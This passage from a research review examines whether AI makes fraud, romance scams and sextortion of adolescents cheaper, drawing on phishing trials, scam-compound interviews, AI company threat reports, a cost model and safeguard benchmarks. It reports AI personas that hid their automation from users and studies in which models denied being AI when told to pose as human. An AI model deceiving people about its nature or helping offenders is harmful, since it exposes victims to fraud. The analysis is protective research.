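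AI was therefore no better than a person at writing a generic email and much worse at writing a personal one. But it could personalise thousands of emails for about three cents each, while the expert needed around seven minutes per email. The study used small models that run on an ordinary server, and *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the institute behind the research, predicts that stronger models will do better. Recipients had also just been trained to spot phishing, which probably lowered all the rates.

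More personal information did not make the AI's emails more effective. People with the most public information online were the least likely to click (6.3%, against about 12% for the others). Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, their emails became vaguer and used less of it directly. People with a large public profile may also be more careful. Either way, this is another reason to doubt that an AI automatically becomes more persuasive as it learns more about someone.

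In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. The click rate across all 268 emails was about 4%.

The study describes these 12 people as "compromised", but they had only opened a web page that told them about the research. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so the 11% rate can't show whether AI made the deception more effective. The lower rate also doesn't mean that older people are more careful than the participants in the 101-person trial, because the emails and recruitment were different. Across all these trials, click rates for emails written by AI alone range from about 4% to 54%, so no single figure can represent the success rate of AI phishing.

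### From a friendly chat to fraud or blackmail

The results are most relevant to romance fraud, where most of the work is building trust. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff take over when it is time to extract money. An AI agent would therefore only need to build enough trust for a person to take over. The week-long trial tested something close to that task, and the German experiment suggests that an AI presented as human can create at least as much closeness as a human stranger.

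The evidence supports the claim that a conversational agent can keep up a false friendship with an adult for a week and sometimes obtain a small favour, such as installing an app. The messages were platonic, whereas romance fraud can involve a romance of several months and the loss of a victim's savings. The evidence therefore does not establish that the agent would take more money from victims than a practised offender would.

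For adolescents, the same evidence is most relevant to slow grooming. The students in Germany believed their partner was a student of the same gender and roughly their own age, which is the closest any of these experiments came to an AI posing as a peer. Adolescents are particularly sensitive to peers, so there is no obvious reason to expect a weaker effect on them, but nobody has measured it.

The results are much less relevant to financial sextortion, in which the offender often spends little or no time building trust and then relies on fear. None of these experiments included a threat, and the qualities participants liked in the AI, such as patience and sympathy, have little to do with how a frightened teenager responds to a threat. If an offender used an AI agent to court the victim for longer before making the threat, the experiments would help predict whether the victim would confide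 in the agent, but not whether they would pay.

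## What is known of AI use by criminal groups

Experiments can show what a conversational agent can do, but not whether criminals use one. The evidence on actual use comes mainly from people who have worked inside scam compounds and from AI companies that found offenders among their customers. Both describe fraud against adults in much more detail than crimes against children.

### How scam compounds divide the work

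Criminal groups in Southeast Asia house online fraud workers in scam compounds, where threats and debts keep many from leaving. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines. Of the 145 insiders they interviewed between 2022 and 2025, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking. The other 30 held higher positions and included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

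The researchers worked out who did which job in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that the division's personnel department confirmed. About 87% of the staff, or some 260 people, contacted targets and built trust with them. The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, extracted money from targets and laundered it.

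The paper's summary generalises from this to claim that 87% of scam labour consists of conversational tasks that software could readily take over. But the figure comes from a single division, and other groups may divide their work differently. It also counts the people assigned to the first two stages rather than the share of their work that a model could do.

Even so, the work is well suited to automation. Nearly all of it is text, and senior staff step in to take the money, so a group could automate the earlier stages without changing that step. Managers also give workers prepared scripts, so people with no experience can start quickly. The scripts could make automation easier, but they also make it less urgent, because unskilled staff can already hold passable conversations.

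### Everyday use of AI in the compounds

In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 insiders they spoke to from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily operations.

The researchers grouped the uses by how many of the 34 interviewees mentioned them. At least 75% mentioned each "routine" use, such as translating messages, improving their tone, drafting replies from the chat history, and swapping faces in short video calls. Fewer than 35%, or at most 11 people, mentioned each "emerging" use, such as model-written opening messages and small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once.

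An AI specialist in one group said in November 2024, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing." Nobody measured either effect. The interviews are good evidence that the groups find AI useful, but they don't show how much more money it brings in.

None of the insiders knew of a group that had completely automated trust-building. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was cheaper than paying an AI company for automated access to its models. This difference in cost matters for whether AI makes these crimes cheaper at all. They also said that groups leave extraction to senior staff because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

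Gressel and colleagues nevertheless consider full automation inevitable. They expect groups to copy any competitor that raises its profits by automating, and they argue that police raids will make large sites full of workers harder to sustain. They had also seen more automation of contact and early trust-building over the previous year. These are reasonable grounds for a forecast, but the timing depends on prices and policing, which are hard to predict.

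The researchers recruited interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and accepted only those who were physically safe and mentally stable, so workers who were still captive are largely missing. The interviews could also miss what a group's software team was testing, because a low-level worker might not know about it.

AI is only one of the commercial tools behind the fraud industry. An Associated Press investigation with FRONTLINE, reported in *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), found that technology from American companies plays a key role in industrialising and globalising fraud.

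### Writing aids in the AI companies' reports

AI companies publish threat reports about customers they have banned for misuse. Their investigators can read an offender's prompts and the model's replies, but they usually cannot see which messages reached a victim or whether the victim paid.

OpenAI's records match what the insiders said. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) discusses scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them were adding AI to their existing methods, mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. They targeted adults in several countries, and many of the schemes involved false investments.

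People stayed in charge in these cases, although the model sometimes wrote much of the conversation. Workers in one Cambodian network pasted in messages that seemed to come from targets and asked ChatGPT to reply as an invented investment expert. Another network staged a group discussion between supposed investors, translated from Chinese in a single block. A target who joined the group would have seen half a dozen people apparently agreeing. A scam centre in Myanmar also used the model for office work, such as planning schedules and assigning dormitory places.

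OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. However, the company can only count the criminal use it recognises. The two kinds of use are also hard to compare, because a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, while a request for advice usually protects only the person who asks.

Offenders outside compounds can also get this kind of help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram whose operator marketed it for romance fraud. The bot offered Anthropic's AI model Claude, which the operator advertised as emotionally intelligent, alongside other companies' models. It drafted replies in several languages and produced images for false profiles, so it helped users both make contact and build trust. Its users targeted people in the United States, Japan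 and Korea, and decided for themselves what to send.

Anthropic judged the scale of this service by its monthly users, who numbered more than 10,000. That figure does not measure how many people the users deceived, and some users may only have been curious. But a ready-made service like this could reach offenders who work alone or in small groups, such as the student in Lagos who blackmailed the Canadian teenager.

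OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that, according to the company, probably worked in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city. The network ran investment, romance and gambling frauds and also impersonated the police. Its workers used ChatGPT to create false identities and to write and translate messages at every stage, from the first approach to the demand for payment. The report does not describe any chats that AI conducted without a person involved.

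The group's messages suggested that it had dealt with hundreds of targets and that some had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. Records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations about escape attempts, also pointed to forced labour, so the people using ChatGPT may have been victims themselves.

### A partly automated romance scam

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for men in Indonesia. The network bought social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Those who clicked reached an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and then directed them to Telegram.

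AI handled the initial contact largely by itself. On Telegram, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both chatted with the men. After gaining a man's trust, they handed him to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him for larger and larger payments. OpenAI calls this mix of an automated chatbot and manual use of ChatGPT unusual among the romance scams it has disrupted.

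The network's effect on victims is uncertain. OpenAI writes that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed into the model. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm either figure. Scammers may exaggerate to impress a supervisor, and some of the targets who chat with them may not pay.

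The size of individual losses is also unclear. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000. At the exchange rates of the time, the demand was worth closer to $1,200.

OpenAI concluded that the advertisements were a key reason people responded. More generally, it judged that the way a scam reaches people significantly affects its success, however much AI the scammers use. This is consistent with the persuasion trials, whose results apply only to people who have already started a conversation.

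### Dating apps run mostly by AI

By April 2026, at least one operation had automated trust-building on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a software studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas that used Claude. In two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had talked with at least 25,000 people.

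The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 to each person. No human typed the messages, and the personas had instructions to hide that they were automated. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users confided a serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character.

The studio also recruited gig workers for the deception. Their profiles appeared among the AI ones, and they took live video calls and followed users on social media, which the AI personas could not do. The workers chose many of their replies from suggestions by another AI model, so the share of profiles that were AI understates how much of the conversation came from software. A successful video call with one match therefore does not prove that a user's other matches are human.

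Of the published cases, this one most resembles the conversational agent in Gressel and colleagues' week-long trial. It is also better documented than the scams OpenAI describes, because Anthropic could count messages its own model had written instead of relying on criminals' boasts. Those counts measure how many people the operation reached, but Anthropic gives no figures for how much those people spent or how they were affected.

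The dating apps made money differently from romance-baiting. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and paid to extend it, so the studio could earn from small purchases throughout the conversation. It didn't need to build up to one large request or have a senior criminal take over. Users had also installed the apps to meet someone, so the studio avoided the difficult task of winning over strangers who weren't looking for company.

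The case is relevant to adolescents because it involved long conversations in return for small payments. A service that charges a little at a time could make money from people whom romance-baiting groups would drop. Someone considered it worthwhile to court tens of thousands of people at once without expecting a large sum from each. Anthropic does not report the users' ages, and its account does not indicate that the studio sought out minors.

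### What AI companies cannot see

The published cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of AI use is. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. A network of thousands of AI-run dating personas is far more likely to appear in a threat report than a scammer who asks for help with the grammar of a message. These reports therefore probably make automation seem more common than it is.

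Routine misuse is also harder to recognise. OpenAI describes a grey zone of requests, such as translations, that could be innocent or criminal depending on what the user does with the result. Its investigators look for patterns across an account's activity, but an offender who makes only occasional requests may leave no clear pattern.

A company can also see only what happens on its own service. The dating-app studio used Claude for the personas' conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so no single company had a complete record. The maker of an open-weight model has no record of its use. The cost of paid access gives criminals a reason to move their automated conversations to such models. If they do, the threat reports could show less automation while it becomes more common.

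Outside tips partly determine which cases come to light. The July 2026 investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and an independent researcher alerted Anthropic to the Telegram bot. Offenders on less closely watched platforms are more likely to go unnoticed. The companies also have an interest in how their reports look, since disrupting a network shows vigilance, while it is embarrassing to have missed one.

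The reports also vary in topic, so they cannot serve as a regular count. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers only covert political campaigns linked to China. It includes no scams, but the network disclosed the following month shows that scammers had not stopped using ChatGPT.

According to both the companies' records and the insiders' accounts, criminals mainly used AI to translate and write messages, while people ran the operation. The records draw on what offenders typed and the accounts on what workers remembered, so their agreement is more informative than either source alone. The agreement is strongest for ChatGPT in Southeast Asian fraud up to 2025. We can infer little from it about other models, other regions or the months since.

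### The search for cases involving minors

None of these six threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describes an AI agent carrying out sextortion of minors, or a person using a language model to chat with the victim in such a crime.

The reports do describe AI carrying out separate parts of what such an agent would do. The dating-app personas sustained friendly conversations with thousands of strangers. In a case from August 2025, a criminal used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations, set the ransoms and write the demands. Anthropic believes at least 17 organisations were affected, including health care providers and emergency services.

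In that case, a commercial model helped with the extraction stage of blackmail, which the persuasion trials did not test. But the victims were institutions, the threats concerned stolen files, and the ransom notes were not part of a relationship. This is far from an agent that befriends a teenager and then frightens them into paying, and no published case in these reports combines the two.

The companies' published reports are not the most likely place to find such a case. The seven types of misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report include scams and surveillance but not child exploitation. Companies must report online enticement to NCMEC, so a company that found such an offender might send the evidence there and never publish it. An offender using an open-weight model would not appear in the companies' published reports or in their reports to NCMEC.

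Police and prosecutors can seize phones and obtain account records, so they are better placed than the publishers of threat reports to find such a case. Europol, Interpol and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) also collect information across borders. Threat reports do not replace court files or these bodies' records, so the absence of a case from the reports does not show that none exists.

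### From scam compounds to child sextortion

The best evidence that the same criminal industry reaches children comes from International Justice Mission, which compared internet addresses and linked 493 reports of online enticement to scam compounds. The organisation obtained location data that apps had collected for advertising from phones at 44 known compounds. It counted a report as likely connected if one of those phones had used the same internet address as the suspect account within 12 hours of the account's first recorded connection. The matches involved 40 of the 44 compounds.

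The true number could be considerably higher. The 44 sites are a small fraction of the 500 or more that Gressel and colleagues suspect. NCMEC had removed addresses it knew were disguised, and the phone data did not cover computers or every app. Some sextortion cases were missing because companies had filed them as reports of abuse images.

But a 24-hour window could also produce false matches by coincidence when many devices share an address. None of the matches had exactly the same time. International Justice Mission does not estimate how many of the 493 could have arisen by chance, so "likely" is a judgement, not a calculated probability.

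International Justice Mission's announcement, *IJM Uncovers Links Between Child Sextortion and Southeast Asia’s Scam Compounds* (2025), refers to financial sextortion, but the data covered online enticement as a whole. Although NCMEC considered this category the most likely to contain financial sextortion cases, it also includes other offences, so some of the 493 reports may not have involved demands for money.

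International Justice Mission considers it unlikely that the groups target children deliberately, though it could not rule it out, partly because survivors of the compounds have described schemes aimed at the general population. Children can still be caught up in these schemes. In one case from press reports the organisation collected, fraudsters told a 14-year-old girl in Singapore that she owed money after a false job application, then demanded images as security. The organisation recommends looking more closely at the compounds with the most matches, in case some groups there have begun to target children deliberately.

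The reports in the study date from January 2022 to August 2024, just before Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI, so they contain no evidence that AI played a part. International Justice Mission linked 52 of the reports to the Poipet area, where OpenAI believes the network it disclosed in July 2026 was based. This makes it plausible that workers with daily access to a language model work near others who blackmail minors, though it doesn't show that the same people were involved.

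Most known offenders in financial sextortion belong to groups in Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, according to International Justice Mission. It also cites a 2025 UNODC report that forced scamming has begun to spread from Southeast Asia to Africa and Latin America, which could bring the compounds' methods closer to those groups. The insider interviews did not cover West Africa, and the Nigerian networks that OpenAI described ran investment frauds, so least is known about AI use among the offenders who most often blackmail children for money.

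## Does automation lower the cost of the crime?

Criminal groups are likely to automate conversations only if doing so is profitable, and insiders at scam compounds said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than software. Whether software becomes cheaper, and for which crimes, depends on how much of an offender's spending goes on conversation.

### Why scammers tell implausible stories

The basic economics of fraud predates language models. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why fraudsters who promise a share of a hidden fortune so often claim to write from a country that many people associate with fraud. In one online collection of such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Naming a less notorious country would almost certainly bring more replies.

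Herley argues that scammers use an absurd story to discourage replies from people who would later become suspicious. Emailing one more person costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. When someone becomes suspicious and drops out, as many do, the scammer has wasted that time. The few who reply despite the absurd story are unusually easy to deceive.

In Herley's model, a successful fraud brings a net gain of G, a failed attempt costs C, and a share d of the population would pay if targeted. Targeting everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in 100 would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt.

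If trying everyone is unprofitable, the scammer has to choose targets, and misses many people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the scammer is fairly good at judging who will pay. When one person in ten would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of those who would. When only one in 100 would pay, it reaches 34%. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

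The cost of conversation therefore keeps offenders from pursuing some people who would give in. As that cost approaches zero, pursuing everybody becomes profitable, as it already is with spam.

Romance-baiting groups filter targets in a similar way. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out a target's job, city and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Workers also dropped people who rarely replied or kept expressing doubts.

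### A break-even condition

Herley treats the first contact as nearly free, which is reasonable for email but less so for social media, where an offender needs accounts that the platform may close. A simple model can include both costs.

Let c be the cost of one first contact, r the share of people who reply, and t the average cost of a conversation with someone who replies, including the conversations that fail. Getting one reply takes 1/r first contacts on average, so the offender spends t + c/r for each person who replies. The offender's expected takings per person who replies are the share of those people who pay, multiplied by the average amount they pay. The crime is profitable only if these takings exceed t + c/r.

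The figures in the following example are invented. A first contact costs $0.05 and 2% of people reply, so the offender spends $2.50 on contact for each reply. AI cuts the cost of the conversation to a twentieth, from $80 to $4 in romance fraud and from $2 to $0.10 in sextortion. The last column shows the costs if stricter account checks raise the price of a first contact to $0.50.

| Invented example | Cost of conversation (t) | Break-even at $0.05 per contact | Break-even at $0.50 per contact |
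|---|---|---|---|
| Romance fraud, human | $80.00 | $82.50 | $105.00 |
| Romance fraud, AI | $4.00 | $6.50 | $29.00 |
| Sextortion, human | $2.00 | $4.50 | $27.00 |
| Sextortion, AI | $0.10 | $2.60 | $25.10 |

At the lower contact cost, automation cuts the break-even point by 92% in romance fraud but by only 42% in sextortion. Sextortion conversations are short, so before automation more than half of the offender's cost went to finding someone who replied, and cheaper conversation doesn't reduce that cost.

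The account checks have the opposite pattern. They raise the break-even point for automated sextortion to $25.10, more than five times what a human offender needed before the checks. Automated romance fraud then breaks even at $29.00, still much less than the original $82.50. The cost of a contact would have to rise to only about 9 cents to cancel the saving from AI in sextortion, but to $1.57 in romance fraud. Automation therefore matters most in crimes that need long conversations, and barriers to contact can outweigh it when conversations are short.

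A lower reply rate has the same effect as a higher contact cost. If only 1% of people reply, automated sextortion must earn $5.10 per reply to break even, more than a human offender needed at a 2% reply rate. Teenagers who ignore messages from strangers therefore make the crime less profitable, even if they never report anyone.

### What a first contact costs

Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. If a $100 identity supports one account, each contact costs five cents if the account reaches 2,000 people, but 50 cents if the platform closes it after 200. The tenfold increase in the example is therefore plausible, although one identity may support several accounts and some accounts need no documents.

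Experts who spoke to the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, argued that even fairly small interventions by technology companies could weaken scam groups' business. One of them, Eric Davis, said the aim was to "make it unprofitable".

AI may make contact cheaper. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Human Security that AI is making it much easier to start a phone farm, a large set of phones that criminals operate together. Contact also takes labour. *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes trafficked staff who spend 16-hour days texting "hello" over and over. Software could do that work, but it would still need accounts to send the messages from.

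Automated conversation would also weaken a defence that Herley proposed, feeding scammers false but plausible targets who waste their time. Herley calculates that when real victims are rare, making them ten times rarer among the apparent targets can reduce the number of victims a thousandfold. The defence works only if wasted conversations take much of the scammer's time or money.

### What a conversation costs

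AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. A model has to process the recent conversation again for each reply, so a long chat costs far more than its replies alone would.

Suppose an agent sends 20 messages a day for 60 days, reading 3,000 tokens and writing 50 for each. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives example prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices the messages would cost about $38, less than $2 of it for writing. With a model at a tenth of the price, they would cost just under $4. The invented figure for automated romance fraud is therefore realistic for a cheap model but too low for an expensive one.

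The most direct study of these costs is *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026), in which AI agents attempted romance scams in a simulated online environment. It found that the safeguards of the most advanced models held up and that very small models weren't capable enough. Medium-sized open models could carry out the scams, and the paper estimates that they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres.

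EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a study that ran 19 models ten times each. A run counted as complete when the agent sent an email asking for a bank transfer. Only 21 runs got that far, at an average model cost of about $0.20, compared with about $0.30 for all runs. If the $0.30 average covers all 190 runs, the total was about $57, or $2.70 per completed run. An offender would avoid the models that fail, so their cost could be lower.

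However, the researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply, so the simulation included no one who talks for a while and never pays. In Herley's account, such people are the main expense. The simulation also left out banned accounts and longer courtships, which the researchers suggest testing next. The saving of more than 90% is therefore good evidence that open models can generate the messages cheaply, but weaker evidence about the cost of each victim who pays.

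Human conversation may also cost less than the example assumes. The Associated Press interviewed Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built with American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. He worked under supervisors who carried electric batons, and he had four days to make each person fall in love.

If a worker like this costs a criminal group $30 a day (again an invented figure) and handles 100 people, each target costs 30 cents a day. That is $1.20 over four days and $18 over 60 days, far below the $80 in the example. An agent on the more expensive model would cost about 63 cents a day per target, about twice as much as the worker, while one on the cheaper model would cost about 6 cents. This difference may be why insiders found automation too expensive in 2024 and 2025, and why their remark may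 soon be out of date.

The comparison also shows that AI writing aids have already reduced labor costs. Full automation would save less per chat when a worker can already handle 100 chats with an AI tool than when a worker can handle only ten. The share of staff who did contact and trust-building in one division, 87%, is therefore a poor estimate of how far costs would fall.

Koorimannil's smuggled records show about 50,000 targets in a month. At a little over 100 people a shift, he could have chatted with only a few thousand of them, even if he chatted with different people every day. Most of the others presumably never replied or soon stopped. This suggests a reply rate of a few percent, similar to the 2% in the example, but it is a rough inference from one worker.

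### Cost studies of automated phishing

Researchers have studied the costs of phishing for longer, and their studies are a useful check on claims that AI makes crime cheap. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of writing a phishing email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. By 2026, the figure in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* was 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Further price cuts will make little difference to phishing because it needs only one message.

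The larger saving is in researching the victim. In 2023, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* predicted that automating this research would bring the cost of personalised phishing close to that of mass phishing. A year later, Heiding and colleagues found that researching a person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while their automated system did both for about four cents, plus one cent to send the email.

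They then estimated profits, assuming that a successful fraud brings in $136, an industry estimate, and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. They valued an offender's time at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. An offender using emails written by human experts would earn $2 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while one using automated emails would earn about $95 an hour more. The researchers conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large groups.

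Building the system would cost about $16,120, mostly for a programmer's time. To recover that cost, an offender would need to email about 10,000 people, or from 3,000 to 54,000 depending on how many clicks lead to a payment.

That range is wide because nobody has a reliable figure for how often a click on a fraudulent link earns money. Heiding and colleagues took the 2.35% from legitimate online marketing and the 54% click rate from their own small trial. If the click rate is instead the 10% that Czybik and colleagues found for personalised AI emails at a university, the number of people needed to break even rises from about 10,000 to about 90,000.

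Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out the work of turning a click into money. On their assumptions, half an hour of human work per click would eliminate almost all of the profit. Phishing that leads to a conversation may easily take that long. The cost of an email is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of a crime that begins with one.

### People with little money

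The break-even model also shows how cheap conversation could make adolescents worth courting, although they rarely have savings.

Suppose a teenager who gives in pays $500, which is more than most paying victims of sextortion lose. In the romance-fraud example, a human offender needs an average of $82.50 per reply to break even, so one in six of the teenagers who reply would have to pay. With automation, the break-even falls to $6.50, and one in 77 would be enough. If the targets are adults who each lose $50,000, a human offender needs only about one in 600 to pay. Automation makes fraud against those adults more profitable, but it could make a long courtship of a teenager worth attempting when it otherwise would not be.

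A worker who courts a teenager for two months has less time to defraud a retired person with a pension. An offender whose software can run another conversation for a few dollars can pursue both.

An offender who wants a teenager's money can still threaten them quickly instead of courting them. In the example, automated courtship costs $6.50 per reply and automated quick sextortion costs $2.60, so the difference is $3.90, compared with $78 for human offenders. With payments of $500, courtship by human offenders is more profitable only if it raises the share of people who pay by about 16 percentage points. With AI, an increase of less than one point is enough.

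No study has measured whether longer courtship would raise payments by that much. Longer courtship would also give a teenager more time to tell someone and a platform more time to notice the offender. The model is therefore some evidence that long, automated courtship of adolescents could become profitable, but it isn't enough to predict that offenders will choose it.

Recent bank figures are consistent with fraud spreading to people with less money. The blog post *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites data from Lloyds Banking Group in Britain for the year to August 2026. Reports of romance scams rose 24% overall and 59% among customers aged 18 to 24, though people over 65 still accounted for 55% of the money lost. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that older Americans lost more than $500 million to romance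 scams last year.

The British increase is weak evidence for the effect of AI. The figures don't show whether AI was used, they cover only adults, and a large percentage rise may start from a small number. Younger customers may also have become more willing to report. If automation is making poorer targets worth pursuing, later figures should show the average loss falling as the number of victims grows.

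Offenders' profits also understate the harm. Herley notes that attacks aimed at everyone burden many people who never pay. With spam, that burden is mostly annoyance, but a child who receives a sextortion threat can suffer severely without paying anything. If a conversation costs ten cents, an offender loses little by threatening children who have no money.

### Languages and staff

A criminal group is limited by more than the cost of each conversation. It also has to find, house and control its workers, and those workers have to write in the victim's language. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies global security, examined two sets of commercial tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One set offered translation in more than 100 languages. The other handled messages on 15 platforms, with automated replies and a way for scammers to pass victims to one another.

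Buyers of such tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments in the Associated Press's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). The total doesn't show how much they would have earned without the tools. But Koorimannil, whose native language is Malayalam, targeted people in at least 17 countries, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a student in Indonesia.

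For adolescents, the loss of the language barrier may matter more than a saving of a few dollars. Teenagers who speak a less common language have had some protection because few offenders abroad could write to them convincingly. The break-even model leaves out this change, since it compares the cost of conversations that a human offender could also have held.

One of the tools also tracked the workers, using AI to analyse their behaviour and changes in the mood of their targets' replies. Criminal groups can therefore use AI to get more out of forced workers as well as to replace them, and the better a group becomes at controlling cheap workers, the less it gains from replacing them with AI.

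### Moving the money

Automating the conversation does not help criminals move the money once a victim agrees to pay. Herley pointed out that thieves could steal millions of bank passwords but still had to recruit and manage "mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Gressel and colleagues likewise expect that people will still do the laundering.

The break-even condition should therefore count only what the offender keeps after these costs. If mules and launderers take half, automated romance fraud breaks even only when victims pay an average of $13 per reply, rather than $6.50. Fixed costs take a larger share of small payments. A $20 charge per transfer is trivial when a victim loses $50,000, but it is a fifth of a $100 payment from a teenager. Gift cards may avoid some of this expense, which could be one reason offenders ask for them.

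A group that can collect from only 50 victims a week also gains little from software that persuades 500. To benefit, it would have to recruit more money mules or choose the richest victims, who again are more likely to be adults than adolescents.

The difficulty of collecting payment protects adolescents only against offenders who want money. In Thorn's survey, more victims had faced a demand for images than for money, and offenders need no mule or bank account to receive an image. Automating conversation saves work for offenders who want images, but barriers to contact would still hinder them.

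## Tests of the safeguards in AI models and services

An AI company can try to prevent misuse by training its models to refuse harmful requests and to admit that they are AI, filtering messages, monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, banning offenders, and warning other companies about them. Researchers have tested the models' behavior and the message filters more thoroughly than the account monitoring, bans and warnings.

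### Training models to refuse

Developers train models to decline requests for help with crimes, including crimes against children. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works at an early stage of the crime, when an offender is still trying to win a child's trust or pass for someone else. They sent 500 requests to seven models. Some read as if they came from a troubled child, and others as if from someone who wanted to exploit one. A response failed if it made the harm easier or deepened a child's dependence on AI.

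Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 did much better overall, but failed on 47% of the requests in one of the two grooming categories. Claude Fable 5 failed on 10% of the requests about sextortion and the abuse of intimate images.

These failures include mild lapses. Three AI models graded each response from 1 (safe) to 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the vote, so a 2 from that model alone was enough to fail a response. Giving an Anthropic model most of the vote could also favour Anthropic's models. However, when the graders accepted one response and rejected another, people preferred the accepted one 89% of the time. A model that refused every request would have scored almost perfectly, so a low failure rate does not show that a model is useful to a victim or a worried parent.

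A model that refuses a request in one form may grant it in another. Refusals are even less likely to stop an offender who is building a victim's trust, because the offender may ask only for a kind reply or a translation. *CAREBench* tested single requests, so it can't show whether a model would notice a harmful plan that emerges over many days.

### AI disclosure

A model that always admitted to being an AI would be much less useful for faking a friendship. Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would admit it when asked. They gave each model the instructions from their week-long trial, which told it to pose as a human, and then asked it five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot. They asked each question 20 times in separate sessions. None of the models disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 responses.

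Newer models more readily disclose that they are AI, unless they are instructed not to. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 17 text models and six speech models. Each model played a role, such as a customer service agent or a companion, and then received a question, written by a real person, about whether it was an AI. When the question was direct, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI 13% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. Across all the text models, the rate ranged from 8% to 92%.

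The improvement largely disappeared when the researchers instructed the three best text models and the three best speech models to conceal that they were AI, as an offender would. Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in close to 90% of cases when it had no role to play, but in fewer than 5% when it had the instruction. The weakness that Gressel and colleagues found in 2025 was therefore still present in leading models in the first half of 2026.

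A company could require a visible AI label in the chat window, but whoever builds the app can leave it out. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Disclosure By Design* that disclosure should be part of the model's own behaviour. Under their proposal, a companion could stay in character when a user asks whether it is their girlfriend, but it would have to tell the truth when asked whether it is human.

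This rule would help only people who ask. *RealityTest* drew its questions from 784 people in 49 countries. They read or heard a scenario, then wrote or recorded what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% asked directly, even though they had been told to find out. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. Many people tried a less direct approach, such as suggesting a video call or asking about the other person's life.

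Still, reliable disclosure could have exposed the agent in the week-long trial at least once. One participant asked the supposed friend whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. Disclosure would do less against an offender who copies a model's replies into the chat by hand, because the offender can answer that question without the model.

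### Content filters

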